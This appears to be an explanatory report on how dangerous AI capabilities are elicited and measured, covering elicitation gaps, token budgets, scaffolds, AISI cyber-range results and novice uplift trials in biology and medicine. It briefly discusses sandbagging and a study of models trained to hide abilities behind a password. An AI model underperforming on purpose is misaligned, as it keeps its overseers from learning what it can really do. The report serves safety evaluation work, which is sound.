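# Dangerous AI capabilities that only experts can elicit: how to measure them and how far to count them

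## What does it mean that only an expert can elicit a capability?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as developing a biological weapon or breaking into a defended computer network. AI developers, some government bodies and some independent groups run these tests before a new model is released. Several large developers have published safety frameworks with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. When the tests find less ability than a threshold specifies, the developer makes a rule-out, a judgement that the model has not reached that threshold.

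*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes three common test designs. A relative assessment compares the new model's scores with those of an older model that the developer already considers safe. A bottleneck assessment tests whether the model gets people past a step that stops most would-be attackers, such as skilled laboratory work. In a threat simulation, people work through a mock version of a long stretch of the attack, some with the model and some without. This last design measures uplift, which is how much better a person or team does with the model than with the best means available without it. In the biology example in the Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, the comparison group has only web search.

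*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, breaks an evaluation into four steps: choose a measure of risk, build a proxy task that resembles the dangerous one, get the best performance out of the model, and extrapolate from the proxy back to the risk. The third step is elicitation, which covers everything a tester does to a trained model to get its best result on a task. The person or team doing it is the elicitor.

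*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models, lists typical techniques. An elicitor can write prompts that push the model to plan or to split up a task, give it a command line or internet access, generate many answers and keep the best, or have several copies of the model criticise one another. Often the elicitor builds a scaffold, which is software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a working loop. The elicitor can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further for the task. AISI describes the work as "part science, part craft" and cites research that equates the gains from such techniques with a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

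### What a failed test shows

If a competent team tries all this and the model still fails, the model may still have the capability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a success proves the model can do at least this much, but a failure does not establish an upper bound, because no principled method exists for telling whether the elicitation was as good as it could have been. A different scaffold or another round of fine-tuning might have worked. The failure shows only that this team did not succeed with the tools and time it had.

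Failures can still be informative. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published example guidelines in March 2024 that sort failures by how easily an elicitor could fix them. Some are spurious, such as when the scaffold cuts off the instructions, or when the model refuses on ethical grounds, which a little fine-tuning would probably fix. Others are trade-offs, where a fix for one task causes problems on another. METR calls the rest real failures, meaning they have no obvious fix. These include true limits of the model, such as muddled reasoning about a technical concept, and cases where good enough tooling might exist but would take a great deal of labour to build or even identify. A capability that only an expert can elicit would be one of those cases, but from the outside it would look just like a true limit. METR described the scheme as "somewhat informed and reasoned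 guesses" that it had not tested by experiment.

In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily show the model was weak at industrial attacks, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-IT part of the exercise and never properly reached the rest. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that by May the model had completed that exercise and a second one in later AISI testing. Anyone who took the April result as the limit of the model's ability would have been wrong within weeks.

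The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test drew out of a model and what a more skilled or better-funded elicitor could draw out. A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, but that is a problem with the model's behaviour that even the most skilled elicitor would face. For misuse by people, the gap that matters is between what the testers can elicit and what the attackers can. Redwood Research calls this kind of testing "human-bounding" elicitation. The test team stands in for a human adversary, and the test is good enough if the team has at least the adversary's labour and skill.

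### Four things that "hard to unlock" can mean

Attackers differ in several ways rather than on a single scale of skill. AISI names three: technical ability to apply elicitation techniques, enough knowledge of the subject to write effective prompts and assess the responses, and computing resources for the more demanding methods. The list should also include the kind of access they have to the model.

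Skill in working with the model means knowing how to prompt it, build a scaffold for it or fine-tune it, and how to tell from the record of a failed run what went wrong. Much of this requires little knowledge of the task's subject. METR says that an attentive person without domain expertise can spot and correct spurious failures caused by the model's disposition, such as giving up early or waiting for a confirmation that will never come.

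Subject knowledge is a separate kind of expertise. The user needs it to ask the right question, to notice when the model is pursuing an approach that won't work, and to tell a correct answer from a fluent wrong one. A chemist may have plenty of it without ever having written a scaffold, while a gifted software engineer may have none. So "only an expert can elicit it" is ambiguous, because the expert could be someone who knows the subject or someone skilled at getting models to perform.

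Even a highly skilled elicitor may lack the access to a model needed to elicit a capability. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box access, where the evaluator can only send queries and read the outputs, from grey-box access to some of the model's internals and white-box access to all of them, including the ability to fine-tune. Safeguards on a public product can hide what the underlying model can do, so testers often use a helpful-only model, a version that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. The Frontier Model Forum explains that safety training masks abilities that even attackers with few resources could reach through jailbreaks (prompts that get round the refusals) or basic fine-tuning.

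Outside evaluators can have better access than the public in some ways and worse access in others. They may have a helpful-only model that no ordinary user will ever see, but very little time to test it. AISI and Apollo Research, another testing group, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues, whereas the public has months with a released model. Evaluators' access also stops being exclusive if somebody steals the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model. Barnett and Thiergart make secure weights a condition of any safety argument that relies on this exclusive access.

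Eliciting a capability can also take money, computing power and time, which are easy to mistake for skill because a well-funded team usually has skill too. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* separates these resources from skill. When the testers raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), performance rose by up to 59%, "requiring no specific technical sophistication from the operator". Large token budgets aren't necessarily expensive. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. A hasty test would miss a capability that appears only at that budget, but a patient amateur could probably elicit it. Those runs still took some expertise, because AISI gave the models a tool that condensed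 their earlier work to fit into memory, and someone had to know that this would help.

A harmless case from mathematics shows how much the four can differ. In April 2026 Liam Price, who according to Nature had no formal training in mathematics and had not yet attended university, used ChatGPT to solve one of the more than 1,000 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős collected. His technique was extremely simple. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reports that he gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of the problem. Access and money were not major obstacles either, because the model came with a subscription.

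Price, an amateur, got the proof out of the model, but it took people who knew the field to recognise what he had and turn it into something others could use. In Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, the mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman calls the raw proof "actually quite poor" and says that it took an expert to sift through it and work out what it meant. He and Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, then shortened it to make the main idea clearer.

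Different groups of people face different mixes of barriers, so evaluators sort possible misusers into actor tiers, which are classes with similar skill and resources. Safety frameworks also do this when they refer to novices or experts. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington think tank, describes each actor as having a ladder with some rungs already in place, such as training, money, materials or staff. The model adds rungs, and harm becomes feasible when the ladder reaches a gate. The same model may bring a state laboratory to the gate and leave a novice far below it. Barnett and Thiergart think that evaluators can probably elicit more from a model than amateurs can, but may fall short of what states can elicit.

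### The elicitation curve

Let *e* be the effort and skill that an elicitor brings, and let *S(e)* be the share of attempts in which that elicitor gets the model to complete a given task. The graph of *S* is the elicitation curve. It should never fall as *e* increases, since a more skilled elicitor can always do what a less skilled one would.

The skill floor is the smallest *e* for which *S(e)* ≥ *r*, where *r* is the success rate that counts as reliable, say 50%. The skill ceiling is the smallest *e* beyond which more skill doesn't raise *S(e)*. If a tester works at level *e₁* and an attacker at a higher level *e₂*, the elicitation gap between them is *S(e₂)* − *S(e₁)*. An expert-only capability is one whose skill floor is so high that few people reach it.

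The letter *e* combines four kinds of difficulty (prompting skill, budget, access and subject knowledge), so a floor for one is meaningful only when the other three are held fixed. The floor also depends on what counts as success. In the Erdős case, the floor for prompting was very low. The floor for subject knowledge was low if success only requires that the output contain a proof, but high if the user must also be able to recognise and explain it.

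AISI has drawn real curves of this kind for one of the quantities inside *e*, computing power. AISI's *More compute, more capability* argues that a model's capability is a curve over the budget and that no single score can stand in for it. On AISI's cyber tasks, each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate:

*S(b)* = *S(b₀)* + *c* · log₂(*b*/*b₀*)

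Here *b* is the budget, *b₀* is a starting budget and *c* is the gain in success rate per doubling. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The budget grows 25-fold, or about 4.6 doublings, so *c* is roughly 5.4 percentage points. At the same rate, gaining another 25 points would take a total budget of 1.25 billion tokens.

Some curves rise steeply at the left and soon level off, so the floor and ceiling are close together and a tester of ordinary competence can elicit nearly all of the capability. *S* behaved roughly like this for computing power on the easier of two cyber benchmarks in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), where gains slowed sharply after 150,000 tokens and nearly all the successes came before 2.5 million.

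A flat curve means that extra effort changes little. It can be flat near the top, where anybody succeeds, or near zero, where nobody does. AISI found that every model's performance on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, levelled off within the model's usual budget. AISI suggests that more computing power helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running the code it has written, and helps little where such feedback is weak.

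When success is plotted against skill, an expert-only capability has a late-rising curve, which stays near zero across most of the range and climbs only at the high end. AISI has found clear examples of the same shape with computing power in place of skill. Models solved about 8% of its cyber tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and none completed a particular long simulated network attack with fewer than 30 million.

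If a tester stops too early, a curve that stays flat near zero looks the same as one that rises late. On the harder benchmark in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, one model gained almost nothing from a much larger budget, in experiments that went up to 5 million tokens. Many of AISI's late successes came beyond that point. AISI's tasks and models were different, so its results are not evidence that this model would have succeeded with more tokens, but the flat curve doesn't rule that out.

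A benchmark score is one point on such a curve, *S* at whatever level of effort the tester applied. A decision-maker also needs to know the slope at that point, because if the curve is still rising, the score is only a lower bound and can greatly understate what the model can do. AISI estimated that one recent model, given 2.5 million tokens per task, succeeds 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take a skilled human about 40 minutes. With 50 million tokens, that task length rose to about 4 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which traced curves on seven benchmarks, reports that scores also depend on whether and how the tester lets a model revise its answers.

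Many published scores come without the information needed to tell how the model was elicited. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) write in *Frontier Lag* that a capability claim without its elicitation set-up is "just a claim about a testing configuration". They audited academic papers that evaluate language models. Among papers on models with an optional reasoning mode, only 21.2% of the full texts disclosed whether it was on.

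Skill, unlike computing power, has no units, and a tester can't increase it tenfold and run the test again. This makes it much harder to plot a capability against skill than against tokens. When a dangerous capability does seem to emerge only at high levels of skill, a developer faces three questions. How far should the capability count towards a threshold if few people could elicit it? How could a tester find the minimum skill needed? And what should evaluators and developers do about the capability in the meantime?

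## How much does skill at working the model change what it can do?

Experimenters can study the effect of skill indirectly, by keeping the model fixed and changing what a skilled elicitor would change, such as the prompts, tools or budget. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed published techniques of this kind and tried to put their gains on a common scale by converting each one into training compute. Suppose a new scaffold lifts a model's benchmark score from 40% to 50%. If the same kind of model would need five times as much training compute to reach 50% without the scaffold, the scaffold has a "compute-equivalent gain" of 5. Most of the techniques had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20.

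Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and researchers mostly publish techniques that work. So these figures are better evidence of what a good technique can add than of how much an ordinary tester misses.

METR measured the gains directly in March 2024, on 195 tasks that ranged from programming puzzles to questions requiring web research. With METR's simplest scaffold, the raw version of GPT-4 completed 5% of the tasks. A version that OpenAI had trained further completed 30% with the same scaffold. METR then improved the prompts, added tools for browsing and editing files, and trained a second model to pick the best of eight proposed actions at every step. These changes raised the score to only 38%, and the 8-point difference could have been due to chance.

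METR tentatively concluded that outsiders can't easily make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent. It still expected substantial room for improvement, partly because it could fine-tune the model it tested only through OpenAI's restricted interface. Making the model look worse was much easier. Two popular open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model.

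A few months later, Sergei Glazunov and Mark Brand of Google's Project Zero security team reported a far larger effect. Their *Project Naptime* gave language models room to reason and the kind of tools a security researcher uses. On one part of the cyber benchmark CyberSecEval 2, the best score rose twentyfold, from 0.05 to 1.00. On another part it rose about threefold, from 0.24 to 0.76, but the maximum score of 1.00 ruled out a twentyfold gain there.

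METR started with a working agent, whereas Glazunov and Brand compared their scores with those from a test in which the model had no tools. That probably explains most of the difference between the gains of 8 and 95 points. In these early experiments, going from poor to competent elicitation made a large difference, while the effect of going from competent to very good elicitation was much harder to detect.

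### Recovering an ability that is known to be there

When a tester can't get an ordinary model to show an ability, the tester has no way to check whether the model had it. Felix Hofstätter, Teun van der Weij and colleagues avoided this problem in *The Elicitation Game*, a paper at the 2025 machine-learning conference ICML, by hiding abilities they knew the models had. They trained models to do badly at a task unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover full performance without it. They also made some models harder to elicit abilities from by using circuit breaking, a training method that disrupts a model's internal processing when the password is missing.

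On multiple-choice questions, good prompting recovered the hidden ability from both versions, but activation steering, which alters the model's internal signals while it runs, did not. On coding tasks, only fine-tuning worked on the tougher version. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever the tester has the access to do it.

A tester who could only send prompts would therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion about the coding ability, at least with the prompts in this experiment. For that ability, the tester's access to the model mattered more than the tester's skill. But somebody had deliberately locked these abilities, and each model could do the task as soon as it received the password. No password can unlock a capability that needs weeks of expert tooling. The experiment is therefore good evidence about which techniques are stronger, but weaker evidence about how often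 testers overlook an ability that nobody hid.

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), Boyi Wei and colleagues at Princeton tested how much an attacker with little money could improve an agent built on an openly available model. They limited themselves to eight hours of computing on an H100, a high-end AI chip. Their methods included making more attempts, allowing longer runs, letting the model revise its own instructions, and training it on its own successes. On InterCode CTF, a set of hacking exercises, the best result was more than 40% above the baseline in relative terms, with no help from outside the system.

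A hobbyist could afford eight hours on one chip, but that figure doesn't account for the Princeton team's knowledge. The team had to choose the methods, write the code and notice when training was going wrong. The result shows that this kind of improvement takes little computing power, but it leaves open how many people could have achieved it.

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies the offensive abilities of AI, tried using prize money to attract outsiders skilled at working with models. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes how it opened two hacking competitions to teams that entered AI agents, with a total of $7,500 in prizes. The best AI teams finished in the top 5% of one contest, which had about 400 teams, and in the top 10% of the other, which had about 8,000. Petrov and Volkov estimate that the agents could reliably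 solve challenges that take a median human participant an hour or less.

$7,500 is a small sum for an evaluator, and it attracted people skilled at elicitation without the evaluator having to find them. But entrants were free to choose their models as well as their scaffolds, so we can't tell from the rankings how much of the performance came from skilled elicitation. People who want to enter such a contest are also hardly typical users.

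### Larger budgets

Giving older models more time to work mostly raised costs without improving results much. AISI explains that many of them soon stopped improving because they lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes. In tests with Irregular, a company that evaluates the security risks of AI models, AISI found that models released from November 2025 onward could make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators normally allowed.

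Irregular let models take up to 1,000 turns on each of its cyber tasks. The average run cost less than $1 on easy tasks and up to $20 on most of the others, though a few of the hardest came close to $100. Since runs can fail, Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If ten runs cost $60 each and three succeed, the cost per success is $200. This figure is high when the budget is too small for any run to finish. As the budget grows, it falls because more runs succeed, then rises again when the extra money only prolongs runs that have already gone wrong.

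AISI's best-known test of long attacks is The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step takeover of a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI gave each run a budget of 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it used up its budget, so AISI expected it to do better with a larger one.

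An attacker with no further skill could also try again. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7^*k*, or about 66% for three attempts and 83% for five. Ten runs are too few to estimate the 30% precisely, and the simulation had no defender, who might notice the first failure.

The token budget also changes how fast progress appears. On AISI's shorter cyber tasks, the best models could complete tasks about 2 hours long 80% of the time with 2.5 million tokens, and tasks about 14 hours long with 50 million. Among models released over the previous year, the trend in this task length was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. An evaluator who kept the old limit for consistency would have underestimated both the models and their pace of improvement.

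Longer tasks need more tokens. In AISI's data, the tokens required grow roughly in proportion to *t*^*α*, where *t* is the time a skilled human would take and *α* is between 0.7 and 1. Doubling the length of a task multiplies the tokens needed by about 1.6 to 2. A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most for severe harm. The relationship is loose, and AISI has tested it only on cyber and software tasks.

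A larger token budget doesn't help on every task. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* compared six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, using the same scaffold throughout. TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro test software work, FrontierMath tests advanced mathematics, and Humanity's Last Exam contains expert-level questions in many subjects. HealthBench is the medical benchmark on which extra tokens had already been found to help little. The researchers raised the budget above the usual level in published tests, let the models submit revised answers, and calculated the effect of splitting the same budget among ten separate attempts.

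| Benchmark | Usual and raised budget, in tokens | Gain from the larger budget, in points | Gain from revised answers, in points | Gain from ten short attempts over one long one, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
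| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 | 28.3 |

The software benchmarks gained little from a larger budget because published tests of them already use large budgets. The gains also varied widely between models. On FrontierMath, which had only 12 problems in this experiment, the spread across models was almost as large as the average gain.

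The last two columns need more caution because they count a model as correct if any of its answers is right, and a real user would have to know which one. On Humanity's Last Exam, revising answers added 25.2 points when the software gave the model feedback on whether each answer was correct, but only 9.3 without it. When a task doesn't provide such feedback, someone has to judge the answers.

### One model, two harnesses

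In one recent case, the set-up changed a model's score on a test of an ability that isn't dangerous in itself. The test, ARC-AGI-3, is a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. In September 2026 its developer, ARC Prize, tested OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, a common name for the scaffolds that testers put around a model. The standard harness works the same way for every company's models. The other uses OpenAI's own system for managing context, which keeps the model's working state between requests and condenses earlier work so that the model can build on it.

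Arbisoft's *Are We Really Entering the AGI Era With GPT-6 Astra?* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, at a cost of about $26,100, and 99.9% with OpenAI's context management, at about $18,800. The two runs also had different settings for how hard the model should think. With both at the maximum setting, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, a gap of about 36 points. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, uses the 99.9% figure.

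The standard harness is fairer for comparing companies, but the higher score is the relevant one for judging what somebody could do with Astra. It also cost less to get and may not have required rare talent. A customer who builds on OpenAI's own tools could benefit from this kind of context management without understanding why it works, while a careful outside tester with a neutral scaffold would miss more than a third of the model's performance. A fairly ordinary user can therefore elicit much more from the model than a skilled tester.

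### A hardened network and a plain instruction

On 1 December 2026 AISI published a result that seems to show that the newest models need little skilled elicitation. Its test, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Unlike earlier AISI simulations, Zero Energy had no planted route for the attacker to find. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that AISI had expected no public model to complete it in 2026.

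According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, AISI gave the models nothing but the objective of gaining administrator control over the research part of the network. The models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier simulations.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra, the September version, succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July, failed every time.

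The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The runs were inexpensive but long, so a tester who stopped at 10 million tokens would probably have recorded a complete failure.

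AISI attached many caveats. It tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off. The network had automated protection on its machines but no security team watching for intruders, one of Windows' built-in defences was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked recent security updates. The network was also much smaller than most company networks and used no cloud services. A mistake in the set-up let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they still had no login details. AISI says they began from "a position of assumed compromise", so the test did not measure whether they could have reached those systems unaided.

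Most of these caveats are about how hard the target was. On elicitation, however, AISI describes its results as a floor and writes that the models' "capabilities likely exceed what we have shared in this blog". According to Help Net Security, a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering the model could all improve the results. Every completed run already succeeded, so on this network any improvement could only make attacks faster or cheaper, but on a harder network it might determine whether the attack succeeded at all.

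Although the instruction was plain, the people running the test were not novices. AISI staff supplied the scaffold, the computing environment and a version of the model without its cyber safeguards, and they knew from earlier work that long runs were worth paying for. But nobody had to tell the model how to attack the network, so the elicitor no longer needed to know how to hack, at least for this target.

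*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside assessment by Irregular, reached a more modest conclusion than AISI did. It found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious weaknesses in a range of targets, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The two findings may not conflict, because Irregular and AISI used different targets and "hardened" has no standard meaning. Differences in budget or scaffold could also have contributed to the different results. Settling the question would require both teams to attack the same network with the same model, and nobody has published such a test.

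Irregular's figures also show that an easy test can hide a large difference between models. On its short network-attack challenges, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% and GPT-6 Astra 100%, but on Zero Energy, Sol scored 0% and Astra 100%.

### Do newer models need less skilled elicitation?

In cybersecurity, plain prompting now achieves things it couldn't a year earlier. In an earlier trial by the policy research organisation RAND, people using chatbots from August 2025 mostly failed the harder hacking challenges in a set, even with eight hours to work on them. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's ready-made coding scaffold, with two of the company's 4.6 models. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking. The models solved every challenge in less than an hour each, for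 under $20 in total, and the human had to step in only when a process froze.

The skill needed for those challenges fell steeply, but RAND changed the model and the scaffold at the same time. An agent that can run its own commands is very different from a chatbot whose suggestions a person has to carry out. The model may now supply some of the skill that users once needed, and Claude Code, which Anthropic's engineers built, may supply some too. The distinction doesn't matter to an attacker, since anyone who can install the software gets both. But it matters a good deal to a tester, because a model that performs well in Claude Code might do badly in a poor scaffold that the tester built.

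A few standard techniques seem to be losing value. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, newer models gained less on all five benchmarks from splitting the compute budget among many attempts. On FrontierMath, the three newest models in that experiment did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. Newer models also tended to gain less from revising their answers on Humanity's Last Exam and TerminalBench. With only six models, these patterns are suggestive at best. They also arise partly because a model that gets more right the first time has less room to improve.

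The trend is the opposite with larger token budgets. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so a tester who limits tokens now misses more than before. In MirrorCode, a test from the research group Epoch AI, models rebuild existing programs from scratch. AISI reports that one recent model used up to 1 billion tokens on this test to make progress that earlier models could not. Newer models still did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set, so a tester can't assume that a set-up which suited the last model will suit the next.

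The two trends are compatible if we distinguish skill from budget. The newest models seem to need less clever prompting and less instruction in the subject, at least for hacking, while getting the most out of them takes longer runs and a scaffold that lets them keep track of their work. Money buys longer runs, and companies increasingly supply the scaffold with the model, so both are less scarce than expertise. But an evaluator with little time or an old scaffold could still get much less out of a model than an attacker without those limits.

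The elicitation gap can close on one task and remain large on harder ones, which is a reason to distrust simple claims that it is closing. The gap is zero on a task where plain elicitation always succeeds, and also on one so hard that even a skilled elicitor fails. Skill can make a big difference only on tasks between those extremes, and as models improve, harder tasks fall into that range. Zero Energy no longer has an elicitation gap for either Astra model, but it may have a large one for GPT-5.6 Sol. Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026) reports AISI's view that Sol might succeed with more time, more computing power or a different set-up. The newest models could be in Sol's position on the next simulation that AISI builds.

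To settle the question, an experiment would have to give each of several generations of models to both ordinary and expert elicitors, on tasks hard enough that neither group always succeeds. None of these experiments did that. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* covered several generations but used a single, deliberately simple scaffold. Palisade had skilled elicitors, but they did not all use the same model. AISI tried Zero Energy without an expert steering the attack.

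Nearly all of the evidence comes from hacking, programming and mathematics, where models can check their own work. Someone who follows a model's advice in a laboratory may not learn that it was wrong until the experiment fails, and may not be able to tell why it failed. A model that needs almost no help from its user to break into a network could still depend heavily on the user for laboratory work.

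## How much does the user's subject knowledge matter, and how much of the result is the user's own?

Researchers have tested how much a user's subject knowledge matters by having people attempt tasks with and without language models. Most of these trials used novices, because the main worry was that a model might make up for missing training.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 biology novices on tasks that need only a computer. Ten, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with language models and tasks with only the internet. The other 47, who could program, did coding and design tasks. Most of these 47 did a single task, either with or without models, and the longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Participants with model access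 could compare answers from several mid-2025 models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

The models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the share of correct answers divided by the share of incorrect ones. An accuracy of 5% means odds of about 0.053, and 4.16 times that is 0.219, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 18%. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87, so the gain is large even at the low end.

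On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in laboratory work, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them. Expert virologists scored 22.2% without models. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% without models and 41.3% with them, while experts without models scored 31.0%. Novices with models therefore outscored experts without them on both tests, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Nobody tested the experts with models, so we don't know how the novices would have compared with them.

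### When a model does better without its user

The models often scored higher alone than the novices did using them. On a test of molecular biology, models alone scored 49.2% and novices with models scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biological research, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. Zhang and colleagues needed no special skill to get the higher scores, since they used a standard multiple-choice prompt with no worked examples.

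There were exceptions. On the pathogen test, novices with models did about as well as the average model alone. On Humanity's Last Exam, they scored 27.8%, above the best model's 21.1%, but a few participants had found the questions online, and the researchers cut that part short. On a long virology design task, novices with models did no better than those without them. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because everyone received the key paper at the start.

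*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger loss in a trial with 1,298 UK adults. Each participant read medical scenarios written by doctors, named conditions that might explain the symptoms, and chose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ respectively, all far weaker than current models. People in a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

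When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming one. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, while their users did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

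In the transcripts, models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because users left things out. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Users also had trouble picking out the correct suggestions, and would have done almost as well by choosing from them at random. About 34% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, compared with about 39% of the conditions on the users' final lists.

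Eliciting the models' answers to the questions in the biology trial took almost no skill, because any novice could have pasted in the question and copied out the answer. An evaluator who judged the models by how these novices performed would overestimate how hard the capability is to elicit. One sentence of advice ("accept the model's answer unless you have a good reason not to") might have closed much of the gap. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Safeguards don't seem to have been a great obstacle either, since 89.6% of the participants with models gave no sign of difficulty in getting past them.

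But a novice who defers to the model is only as accurate as the model. When participants with access to models in the biology trial said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time. Errors matter more in a laboratory, where a wrong step can waste weeks, than on a benchmark, where a wrong answer loses one mark.

A model that scores well "alone" has also had help from whoever wrote the question. Experts write most benchmark questions, and they use the right technical terms, include the relevant facts and leave out most distractions. In the medical trial, doctors had already turned a patient's situation into a clear written case. These scores therefore measure what a model can do once somebody has posed the problem well. A person with a real project has to notice the problem and work out how to describe it.

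Subject knowledge doesn't guarantee good use of a model. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors with language models were only marginally better at diagnosis than doctors without them, and both groups did worse than the models alone. In another study, radiologists gained nothing from AI help in reading chest X-rays, and the AI again did better alone. Experts have more reason than novices to overrule a model, and they will sometimes be wrong to do so.

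### Novices in the laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) put 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, in a working laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without the usual safety classifiers. The other half had only the internet. Everyone attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product. The instructions gave only the goals, so participants had to find the methods and choose the materials themselves.

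On the trial's main measure, four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). These results show no sign of a benefit, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without.

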